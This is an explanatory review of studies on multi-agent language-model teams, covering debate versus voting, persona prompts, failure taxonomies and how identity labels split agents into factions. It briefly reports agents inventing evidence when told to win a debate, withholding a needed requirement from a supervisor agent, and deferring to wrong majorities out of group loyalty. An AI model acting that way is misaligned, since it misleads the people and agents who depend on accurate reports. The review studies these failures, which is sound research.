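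A persona's content mattered more than its length, which explained less than 9% of the variation in cost. The descriptions were also only 11 to 19 words long, so these results don't make a case for short prompts. A Gothic novelist persona doesn't help with arithmetic, whereas the personas that helped Yang and colleagues' teams, such as "expert mathematician", at least suited some of the questions. The results don't cover instructions about the task itself.

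Even sensible personas have mixed effects on single models. *Principled Personas* (2025), which covers nine models and 27 tasks, found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in a persona could lower scores by almost 30 points. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every version of an expert persona lowered MMLU scores, but long versions improved writing and information extraction. A persona that improves a report's style may therefore make its facts less reliable.

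### Transcripts that ran out of room

Ferreira and colleagues' first results made debate look worse than it was. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a debate transcript grows every round. Some models write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning per answer. When the transcript nearly filled the window, these models had no room left to reply and returned an empty answer, which the scoring program marked wrong.

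This problem affected five models. With seven agents, 93% to 100% of Qwen3.5-27B's last-round answers were empty on three of the tasks. Nothing crashed, so the failure looked like poor debate performance. Across 276 comparisons, debate appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points. After the researchers reran the affected debates with a context window of 131,000 tokens, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

A second error favoured debate. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, debate initially led voting by 3.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The software should have let reasoning models write up to 40,960 tokens, but it failed to recognise some of their names and stopped those models at 4,096. This hurt voting more because its models answered separately, while debaters could finish early by building on each other's conclusions. With the correct limit, debate scored 54.3%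 and voting 54.9%.

Similar problems may remain in the study's smaller side tests. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B scored 72% with one agent and 61% with a vote over nine answers. Voting shouldn't normally lower the score by 11 points, so cut-off answers are a plausible cause.

Ferreira and colleagues' rule is that the context window must be at least as large as the number of agents times the number of rounds times the longest allowed answer. Five agents that write up to 8,000 tokens in each of three rounds need room for 120,000 tokens. A designer should also count empty and cut-off answers separately from wrong ones, since changing the model or prompt can't fix a transcript that doesn't fit.

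### The case for mixed debate

The best-known evidence on the other side is *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). They first tested five debate methods with same-model teams on nine benchmarks and four models. In the 36 combinations of benchmark and model, no method beat a single model reasoning step by step more than 20% of the time. They then mixed models by sending each call at random to either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, and the debate methods performed better.

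Zhang and colleagues set each debate method to about six model calls, so mixed and same-model debates had similar budgets by that count. But their mixed-model results don't include a vote over separate answers, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out. The only baseline without debate is the average of single answers from the two models, which used far less computing.

The improvement is also smaller when mixed debates are compared with the better of the two same-model versions, which a designer would use, instead of the average of the two. Mixing still beat the better version for three of the methods but did worse for a fourth, AgentVerse. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), which tested teams of three small models, mixed debates only occasionally beat the best same-model team.

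Zhang and colleagues' finding is compatible with Ferreira and colleagues', because mixing models can improve a debate even if a vote over the same models does better still. Ferreira and colleagues also found a sign that mixing helps debate, since mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for same-model teams.

A better-designed conversation might change the result. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of different models look for errors in another model's work while a judge made the final decision. Some debaters invented evidence when told to win, and the stronger model often gave up a correct objection when told to agree. The researchers' version asks debaters to supply what the other has missed, admit doubts and quote the source, and software checks that the quotations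 are exact. They report that this version beat both repeated sampling and voting with the same token budget.

This is the strongest evidence here that conversation between different models can be worth the computation it uses. The method suits error-finding because one debater can point to a flaw the other overlooked, which the judge can then examine. However, part of the gain may come from the quotation check, which an ordinary vote lacks.

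### Short questions and long tasks

Most of these experiments use questions with one short answer, and every agent receives the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that in this situation messages can't add information about the answer. Messages can only help an agent make better use of the information it already has, and separate attempts may do that just as well.

Agents on a long task often have different information. In the delivery-date team, for example, the tester has run the program and the writer hasn't. Voting wouldn't give the writer the test results, so Ferreira and colleagues' findings don't justify replacing their exchange with separate attempts.

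But agents that have something to share may not use it well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama-3.1-8B different parts of the evidence for a four-option choice. The agents chose the right option 18% of the time after debating, while a vote over 30 answers based on partial evidence was right 1% of the time. Both did worse than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time, and a single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. When one agent can hold all the relevant material, giving it everything may be better than splitting the material among several agents.

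Open-ended work also changes what counts as a good result. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting in mixed teams on two sets of creative problems. Debate scored 85.6 and 84.1 for quality, while voting scored 79.2 and 78.8, but the ideas became less varied even though the teams contained different models. Debaters can improve an idea, which a multiple-choice test doesn't reward, whereas a vote can only select an existing one.

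Long tasks also make the control harder to build, because nine attempts at a large program would be expensive and a judge or a set of tests would have to choose among them. But a debate about a large program would fill the context window much sooner than one about a quiz question. Ferreira and colleagues didn't test code generation or give their agents tools, and their largest model is far smaller than the frontier models that companies use for such work. Personas hurt stronger models less, and debate had a slight lead in all-strong teams. Both results are reasons to repeat the comparison with frontier models before applying the findings to them.

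## How much each agent should be told

Personas are only one ingredient of a prompt, so the harm they do to small models doesn't settle what else a designer should tell an agent. El Kandoussi recommends a minimal identity prompt, while developers of working systems often recommend the opposite and spell out each agent's job in detail. The two sides are mostly talking about different parts of the prompt, which can contain four kinds of information:

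- **Identity:** the agent's name and who else is present. ("You are Agent-B. Agent-A and Agent-C are also here.")
- **Role or persona:** a job or a character. ("You are the tester.")
- **Task specification:** what the result has to be like. ("Skip weekends and public holidays, treat 24 December as a closing day, and return a date.")
- **Coordination rules:** who does what, who tells whom, and when to stop. ("Send every failed test to the writer. Only the reviewer may end the work.")

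### Failures in 1,642 runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for careful instructions. The researchers ran seven open-source multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks, and kept a full record, or trace, of each run. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but the tasks differed too much to rank the systems by these rates.

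Six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. They worked without a preset list of failures and wrote down what went wrong until further traces showed no new kinds. Three of them then labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

OpenAI's o1 model used the finished definitions to label all 1,642 traces. Its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.77. About one in six of its labels was wrong by the experts' standard, and it missed nearly a quarter of the failures they had marked. The shares below add up to 100%, so they are shares of all labels, not of runs.

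| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
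| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

One of the paper's diagrams calls the first group "poor specification" and gives it 37.2%, apparently from an earlier version of the data. That name could mislead readers into thinking that around 40% of failures come from telling agents too little. An agent that disobeys its task or role was given an instruction and didn't follow it. Repeated steps and lost history could come from the program that runs the loop as easily as from the prompt. Only the failure to recognise when to stop points fairly directly to a missing rule. In the second group, adding a sentence to the prompt might also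 get agents to ask for clarification.

More detailed instructions don't guarantee that agents will follow them. ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, was asked for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word every day, but it wrote a program with a fixed word list. When the request explicitly ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev still used one and introduced new errors.

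The totals also include many failures by weak models. In 200 of the runs, the agents used CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023. These runs received almost seven labels each, compared with about 2.5 when the same two systems used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The CodeLlama agents repeated steps, the most common failure in the table, in 196 of the 200 runs. The study's stronger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind those now in use.

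### What a label shows about causes

A label records something that went wrong during a run, which may not be why the task failed. Cemri and colleagues compared labels in successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, another simulated software company. Their percentages correspond to 22 successes and 38 failures. The annotator found agents disobeying the task specification in six successes (27%) and eight failures (21%), so this problem was no more common in failed runs.

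Failing to recognise when to stop looks more serious, because it appeared only in failed runs. The paper treats it as a critical fault, but the evidence comes from only four runs.

Even when a labelled mistake did cause the failure, the label may not identify the remedy. In one trace, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it asked for correct credentials without mentioning the phone number. This mistake is labelled "withholding information". A coordination rule that agents must report such requirements might have prevented the failure, but so might a task specification that told the supervisor which username to use, or code that rejected an email address.

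Judge models can also assign different causes to the same failure. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, they disagreed about the finer categories of failure even with identical inputs and definitions. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a method for tracing failures to their causes, still calls understanding why agent systems go off course a "critical research gap".

### Better prompts and better structure

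Changing a system and rerunning it tests a cause more directly. Cemri and colleagues did this with two systems, trying better prompts and then a new structure in each.

The first was a mathematics team built with AG2, a toolkit for agent conversations. Originally, a student agent worked with an assistant that could run Python. The better prompt had a clearer layout, steps for checking the answer, and a rule to return "None" when a problem lacked information needed to solve it. The new structure replaced the pair with a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

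In the second system, ChatDev, the better prompts clarified who reported to whom, let the chief executive agent end discussions, and told the tester to look for unusual cases. The new structure let work go back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that it had satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds.

| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
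|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 mathematics problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, same problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short functions) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The AG2 figures are averages over six repetitions. Better prompts raised the scores of both GPT-4 and GPT-4o by about five points. The new structure helped GPT-4o about as much, but its small gain with GPT-4 could be due to chance (p = 0.4).

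The rule about missing information may account for part of the improvement. In one AG2 trace, the assistant correctly explains that a problem can't be solved with the information given, but the other agent keeps telling it to continue. The original prompt didn't include an acceptable way to answer such a problem. However, the verifier in the new structure had the same rule, and GPT-4 improved very little with that structure, so the rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

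The ChatDev results are weaker evidence. On the 32 programs, the scores correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes. The paper reports only one score for each version, so three extra successes could easily be luck. Its main text also attributes the larger gain to an added step that checks the program against the overall goal, but its appendix attributes it to the new structure.

The paper prints five of ChatDev's prompts before and after the rewrite that improved them, and the two sets have roughly the same total length. Much of the programmer's original prompt is a list of programming languages. The new one has a shorter list and adds a sentence about whom the programmer reports to. The tester's prompt got longer, but the chief executive's got shorter. The original prompts already gave each agent a paragraph about its job, so this experiment didn't test a minimal prompt.

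Cemri and colleagues also counted labelled failures before and after the repairs and concluded that changing the structure worked better than changing the prompts in both systems. The accuracy figures for AG2 don't support this. The improved prompts scored higher than the new structure with GPT-4 and about the same with GPT-4o, so fewer labelled failures didn't mean more correct answers.

### Telling agents to think about each other

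*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, by Christoph Riedl, varies prompts more systematically. In the guessing game mentioned earlier, ten GPT-4.1 agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

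Agents do badly in this game when they all behave identically. Suppose the target is 123. If all ten agents choose 12, the total is 120, which is too low. If they all then switch to 13, the total is 130, which is too high. To reach 123, some agents have to change their number while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

1. The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to guess the midpoint of the range that was still possible.
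2. The persona prompt added a character with a name, a job and a personality.
3. The third prompt kept the persona and also asked each agent to consider what the others might guess and to choose a number that complemented theirs.

Agents differed more consistently from one another when given personas, and more consistently still with the added instruction. A further measure of coordination was how well three agents' current guesses predicted the group's next error. After corrections for chance and for trends over time, this measure was around zero for the first two prompts and clearly positive for the third.

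A few sentences of prompting changed how the groups behaved, but their success rates did not differ significantly. A further analysis suggested that the third prompt helped indirectly by making the agents' guesses more complementary, but the estimate was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

The paper reports that three other capable models succeeded more often with the persona prompts than with the plain one. But one of them, Qwen3, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning, partly because agents kept trying to work out what the others were thinking.

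Every group told to consider the other agents also received personas, so the experiment can't show whether that instruction would work without personas. It also didn't test a minimal prompt, since even the plain version included a strategy for the game.

### Agents that choose their own roles

Prompts often assign each agent a role. Dochkina (2026) argues in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* that designers should give capable agents a mission and a way of working together, then let them choose their own roles. The study covers more than 20,000 runs, eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks are synthetic business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. A separate language model scores each solution out of 1.0 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practicality.

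The main comparison involves four ways of organising a team:

- **Coordinator:** one agent assigns the roles, and the others then work at the same time.
- **Sequential:** agents work in a fixed order, read everything their predecessors have finished, and choose a role or sit out.
- **Broadcast:** all agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make their final choices.
- **Shared:** all agents choose at once, with access only to a record of roles from previous tasks.

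In a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, the sequential design scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640, broadcast 0.510 and shared 0.503. With 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential design scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767. The gap was similar with DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713).

Agents chose their own roles in three of the four designs, and two of those had the lowest scores in the pilot, so these results don't show that self-chosen roles are better. The sequential design differs from the others in letting later agents read finished work. Dochkina attributes its success to this, an explanation that has more to do with information than with roles. The drawback is that the design takes longer, because 16 agents have to work one after another.

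A smaller test comes closer to isolating the effect of roles, because it compared free and fixed roles for eight agents within the same way of working. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. On the underlying 16-point scale, Claude scored about 0.3 points higher with free roles, and GLM-5 about 0.9 points lower.

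Dochkina concludes that only models above a certain level of ability benefit from choosing their own roles. That threshold is a guess, because it is based on two models, one with a small gain and the other with a larger loss. The paper also counts GLM-5 as a strong model in its main comparison but places it below the threshold in this one. The advice to drop assigned roles is therefore based on a very small benefit for one model, and another model did the scoring.

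However a team assigns its jobs, some agent must do the essential ones. Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025), in *PublicAgent*, removed agents one at a time from a team that answers questions using public datasets. Without the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it, the system often failed completely. Without the agent that clarifies the question or the one that writes the report, the answers got worse. Removing an agent removes a whole step as well as its instructions, so these results don't show how detailed the instructions need to be.

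### Three agents and one semiconductor shortage

Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes what can happen when instructions are too vague. The system's lead agent divides a research question among subagents, which search in parallel.

Anthropic's engineers at first let the lead agent delegate with short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The engineers concluded that each subagent needs a goal, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its part of the task.

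The engineers also found that agents were bad at judging how much effort a question needed. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. The engineers added rough rules to the prompt: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. They describe their general approach as teaching good habits rather than imposing rigid rules.

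The post reports experience and gives no scores for vague and detailed delegation. Its 90.2% improvement on an internal test compares the multi-agent system with a single agent. The subagents worked separately and could not see which topics the others had taken, which plausibly explains the duplicated searches.

In this system, the lead agent has general instructions about how to delegate, and it writes each subagent's specific assignment when a question arrives. A designer can therefore keep a subagent's system prompt short and still give the subagent a detailed task.

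### Short on identity, detailed on the task

The studies seem to disagree partly because they changed different things:

| Study | What changed | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| El Kandoussi | Identity | Not measured |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Persona | Usually worse in small models |
| Cemri and colleagues, AG2 prompts | Task specification, including how to check answers | About five points better |
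| Cemri and colleagues, ChatDev prompts | Roles, coordination rules and testing instructions | Three more successes in 32 |
| Riedl | Persona, then a coordination rule as well | No significant difference with GPT-4.1 |
| Dochkina, free or fixed roles | Who chooses the role | Slightly better for Claude, worse for GLM-5 |
| Anthropic | Task specification and coordination rules | Less duplicated work, by the engineers' account |

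It is reasonable to keep descriptions of identity and of personas unrelated to the work short, and to give detail on facts the agent can't work out for itself, such as which days the shop is closed, which part of the job belongs to another agent, or what to return when a problem has no answer. None of these experiments varied prompt length while keeping the content the same, so they don't show whether long prompts are harmful in themselves.

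*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches in one system, which carries out technical tasks on a computer. Each agent's prompt describes the working environment, the agent's responsibilities and place in the workflow, and the rules for using tools and finishing. The instruction for communicating with other agents is much shorter: when you finish or get stuck, write a summary of what you did. Later agents read the summaries but not the full record of the work. The paper doesn't compare this combination with other prompts, so it shows that the combination can work, not that it is best.

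In the delivery-date team, adding one line about the 24 December closing to each agent's task specification means the tester doesn't have to rely on the writer's summary for that information.

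## Model names and group labels in cooperative games

A prompt that tells an agent who else is present must refer to the others by some name or label. El Kandoussi recommends neutral labels over real model names because real names made his agents' messages more alike (similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.77), but he didn't measure results. Games in which a group has to reach a decision together have a measurable result, because the group either succeeds or runs out of time.

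### Electing a leader and removing members

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran two such games with teams of 9, 12 or 25 agents. In Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader in each round, and the group succeeds when one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes. In Exclusion, every agent votes to remove one of the others. An agent leaves when about two thirds of the group vote against it, and the group wins once only two to five agents remain. The limit is 20 rounds, or 30 for Exclusion with 25 agents.

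Each agent casts a vote and sends a short message to two others of its choice, which read it in the next round. The group wins or loses together, and no agent gains anything by supporting a candidate that runs on its own model.

The agents ran on small open-weight models from up to five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Teams of nine used three families, teams of twelve used four, and teams of 25 used all five. In half of the experiments the families were equally large, and in the other half one family had more members than the rest. What changed between conditions was the label in the prompt:

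- **No label:** each agent has a number, such as agent_3, and the prompt lists the others by number.
- **True label:** the prompt adds every agent's model family, as in "agent_3 (Qwen)".
- **Shuffled label:** every agent gets a false family, and the others see the same false family.
- **Colour label:** colours such as teal and coral replace the family names. In one version, all agents from a family share a colour. In the other, each colour covers agents from at least two families.

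The false labels were convincing because the models were poor at identifying themselves. When Del Giudice and colleagues gave models a false label and asked which family they belonged to, 78% of the answers repeated the label and 11% named the true family.

### How to find a faction in the votes

Suppose agent_1 sends its vote to agent_2 in four rounds, and three of those times agent_2 votes the same way in the next round. The link from agent_1 to agent_2 then has a strength of 3/4. Repeating this calculation for every pair of agents produces a network called the agreement graph.

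Del Giudice and colleagues report a faction only when the network meets two conditions. First, links between agents with the same label must be stronger, on average, than links between agents with different labels. Second, the network must fall into clusters that match the labels. A standard program finds the clusters from the number of matching votes, without access to the labels, and the researchers then score how well the clusters match the labels. The score is about 0 when they match no better than chance and 1 when they are identical.

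Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with family labels, true or shuffled, and in none of the 12 without. Each experiment had 50 runs. Without labels, the match between clusters and real families was between 0.02 and 0.08. With true labels, it was 0.24 to 0.53 in Leader Election and 0.55 to 0.76 in Exclusion. With shuffled labels, the clusters matched the false families (0.18 to 0.35 in Leader Election and 0.55 to 0.69 in Exclusion) and mostly did not match the real ones. The two exceptions were teams of nine with unequal families, where the false labels inevitably overlapped with the real families.

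The messages show the same thing. One Qwen agent with a GPT label wrote that supporting a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence".

Both tests treat two agents that never exchanged messages as never having agreed, so a faction could partly reflect whom the agents write to, and not only whose votes they follow. A further check suggests that the votes do shift, because just before an agent answered, its model tended to assign a higher probability to the votes of agents with the same visible label than to those of others.

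### The price of the labels

The true labels made the groups slower, more expensive and less successful. Each cell gives the average without labels, then with true labels:

| Task | Agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
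| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

The paper's summary reports that labels lowered average success from 96% to 81%, with 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens. The success figures match the average of the first five rows, which leaves out Exclusion with 25 agents, a set-up that was nearly impossible even without labels. If it were included, the average would fall from 81% to 67%. Exclusion with 12 agents accounts for over 40% of the drop from 96% to 81%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. Shuffled labels also lowered success, usually by slightly less than true labels.

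The science questions came from GPQA Diamond and had known answers. Agents discussed a question while electing a leader, whose answer became the group's. Success fell by seven or eight points, about half the average fall in the two games. A group could fail by electing an agent with a wrong answer or by electing nobody, and the paper doesn't report these failures separately.

One transcript shows the first kind of failure. A Qwen agent with the right answer voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, explaining that "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, the first agent read the same wrong answer from two Qwen agents and adopted it. The group then elected the agent that the first agent had voted for.

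The games may exaggerate the effect of labels on a working team. When any leader is as good as any other, a label is one of the few things an agent can base its choice on, and three to five labels split the group into as many rival camps. Agents that write and test a program can base their decisions on better evidence, such as test results. The smaller loss on the science questions fits this explanation and is probably closer to what a designer should expect. Even those groups, however, had to hold an election, which most real teams don't need.

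### Why neutral wording is not enough

An agent might back "Qwen" because its training data praised Qwen. Colours have no such reputation, but factions also formed in every experiment with colour labels. In Exclusion with nine agents and equal families, the clusters matched the colours with a score of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for true family names. When each colour covered several families, the score was 0.95. Del Giudice and colleagues don't report rounds, tokens or success for the colour experiments, so we can only infer that these factions also hurt performance.

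The groups without factions also had labels. Each agent had a number, which the others used to vote for it and write to it. No two agents shared a number, whereas every family name and colour was shared by at least two. A designer who replaces "GPT" and "Qwen" with "Team Blue" and "Team Green" therefore hides the models without removing the problem. Names such as Blue-1 and Blue-2 would probably have the same effect, since the agents can still see who is blue. Each agent needs a unique label that doesn't identify a subgroup, such as Agent-A or Agent-B.

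Real model names may therefore be harmless in some teams. If the delivery-date team's writer, tester and reviewer run on three different models, each already has a unique model name. The experiments didn't include such a team, so they give no reason to expect factions in it. El Kandoussi's mixed chats were similar, although some of his models shared a family name.

### Similar messages and divided votes

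Real names made agents more alike in El Kandoussi's chats but divided them in these games. These results are compatible because El Kandoussi compared the kinds of message that agents send, while Del Giudice and colleagues compared the choices that agents make.

In a hypothetical game, three of six agents are labeled Qwen and three are labeled GPT. All six spend the game telling named allies what to do and agreeing with them, so their message profiles are the same and their similarity is 1. But the Qwen-labeled agents vote for agent_1 and the GPT-labeled agents vote for agent_4, so the group fails because neither candidate reaches 75%.

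Labels can have this double effect because they give every agent the same new subject to discuss. In the 12-agent games, between 32% and 62% of messages mentioned a model family when agents had true labels, and none did when there were no labels. However, nobody has measured both effects in one team. El Kandoussi's agents didn't vote, and real names made them assign fewer tasks and express less agreement, so the rise in similarity he found must have come about differently from the one in the example.

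A model's writing style could in principle reveal its identity even when its name is hidden. Del Giudice and colleagues tested this by measuring how predictable each model's messages were to the others. Messages were slightly more predictable to models from the same family, with or without labels. But without labels, no factions formed along family lines, so the clues in the writing style weren't enough to cause them in this experiment.

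### Hiding which answer is one's own

An agent in a debate usually receives its own last answer, labeled as its own, followed by its peers' answers. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these labels and put the answers in random order. In their main experiment, the agents were copies of one model, and each read a single peer's answer.

When the two answers differed, the researchers counted how often the agent switched to the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. Copies of one model are equally good on average, so an answer's source alone is no reason to trust it more. With the usual marks, Qwen2.5-32B switched in 80% of disagreements over medical questions and kept its own answer in 19%. Without the marks, the figures were 51% and 49%. Across five models and four sets of questions, the marks shifted agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations.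 Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which favoured its own answer more when the marks were present.

Removing the marks left accuracy largely unchanged. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often, and replaced a wrong answer with a peer's right one 15% less often. Choi and colleagues argue that hiding the source of an answer should not improve accuracy in general, because it adds no information about whether the answer is correct.

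This kind of anonymity suits agents that all answer the same question, but it would be inconvenient in a team whose agents have different roles, where the tester has to be able to identify which tests it ran.

### Following a wrong majority

A group label can also affect whether an agent holds on to a correct answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) first tested 12 open models individually and, for each model, kept only the questions it answered correctly. The model then saw these questions again, preceded by the answers of seven scripted participants, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons.

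The groups were of three kinds: blue and green, AI and human, or the model's own family and GPT. Averaged over the three, the models adopted the wrong answer this often:

| Who gave the wrong answer | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

As in the voting games, meaningless labels were enough to influence the models. A majority labelled green swayed models labelled blue only 4.2% of the time, the lowest rate for any kind of group. When one participant from the other group gave the right answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group, the rate of wrong answers rose to 21.4%.

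Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The averages in the right-hand column do not differ significantly from the 6.7% average without labels, though small effects remained for blue and green. A designer who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore bring the bias back.

The 7.6% looks like a benefit of labels only because the majority was always wrong. An agent that discounts outsiders may also ignore them when they are right, which Soffer and colleagues didn't test. For voting, the greater concern is that labels make agents in one group repeat each other's mistakes, which lowers the effective team size. The researchers recommend that every agent commit to an answer before reading the others' answers, so that labels can't influence its first judgment.

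### Whether newer models take sides

Nearly all the models in these three studies are small, and most are well behind those that companies now use. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, including recent ones, in a different game. Each agent belonged to one of two groups with arbitrary names and divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other.

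When an agent couldn't keep any points for itself, the label alone often produced strong favouritism. GPT-5.4 gave its own group about nine points more than the other group. When it could keep points, the gap fell to about four. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a clear label effect, the median gap fell from about six points to about two. Bias from a bare label may therefore arise partly because agents give up no points by taking sides, as is the case when they vote in Del Giudice and colleagues' games.

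GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points almost evenly in both versions. But when Chen gave them an invented record in which each group had favoured its own members, GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 favoured their own group by more than five points, and Opus 5.5 by less than one. Some capable models may therefore join a faction that weaker teammates have started, even if they would not start one themselves. The voting games still need to be repeated with frontier models, because sharing points is a different task from electing a leader.

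Chen's results also support giving agents stable labels rather than none, because an agent can judge others by their past behaviour only if it can tell them apart. In one test, one member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards it and one outsider had been generous. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models then favoured that outsider.

### Names in more than one place

Leaving names out of the system prompt is not always enough to hide them, because other parts of the software can reveal them, as the error notices did in El Kandoussi's chats. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) studied two ways this can happen in a system that rates political statements.

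Three agents score each statement from a critical, a balanced and a charitable point of view. Before they start, they receive a fact-checking report that includes the name of the model that wrote it. If their scores differ enough, they enter a second round, in which each agent reads the others' scores, reasons and model names and can revise its own scores.

Dietrich measured how far agents moved towards the average score of the other two, then subtracted the movement with names hidden from the movement with names visible. A positive number means that agents moved further towards the others' scores when names were visible.

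| Team | Names hidden in the second round only | Names hidden everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.009 | +0.030 |
| Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.018 | +0.037 |
| Three copies of GPT-5.2 | +0.003 | +0.087 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 |

Hiding names only in the second round seemed to make no difference. Hiding them everywhere reduced the pull in the same-model teams and increased it in the mixed team. Dietrich concludes that a partial test is misleading because the two routes have opposite effects that cancel out. But the first column doesn't show any cancelling, because the fact-checker's name was visible on both sides of that comparison. Its near-zero results mean only that the names in the second round had little effect. A partial test can still mislead, since a designer who tests one route learns nothing about the other.

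The opposite signs are much less certain. The study used only 30 statements, with five runs each, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The table's two columns come from separate experiments, both of which included a version with every name visible. Those two versions should have given the same result, but the movement differed by 0.062 for the Gemini team and 0.037 for the mixed team. These differences are larger than the apparent effects of hiding the names (0.037 and 0.031, respectively). The study also didn't measure whether the final scores were better.

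### Keeping the names outside the conversation

Anonymity is a disadvantage when a name conveys useful information. For example, Pappu and colleagues' teams did better once they knew who was strongest on each question, and hiding every sign of ability would prevent that.

Choi and colleagues tested for this drawback by giving one agent the persona of a doctor for the medical questions. Without the identifying marks, other agents adopted the doctor's answers a third less often, but the same was true of a plain assistant's answers. The doctor was also no more accurate than the assistant (both scored about 80%), so the test could not show whether a team does worse when it cannot identify a real expert.

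Telling agents who is good at what is also risky, because they can't check the claim. Soffer and colleagues described the seven participants as "safety-aligned" in a variation on their experiment. The models then adopted the wrong answer 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% without that description.

Del Giudice and colleagues propose storing the model names only in the orchestrating program. It can keep a private table that links Agent-A, Agent-B and Agent-C to their models and versions, and use it to assign work, trace faults and answer an auditor's questions. The agents would see only descriptions of abilities relevant to the task. The researchers didn't test such descriptions, and one such as "good at mathematics" becomes a shared label as soon as several agents have it. It may be safer for the program to use this information without showing it to the agents, for example by sending the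 mathematics to the model with the best measured results or by giving that model's vote more weight.

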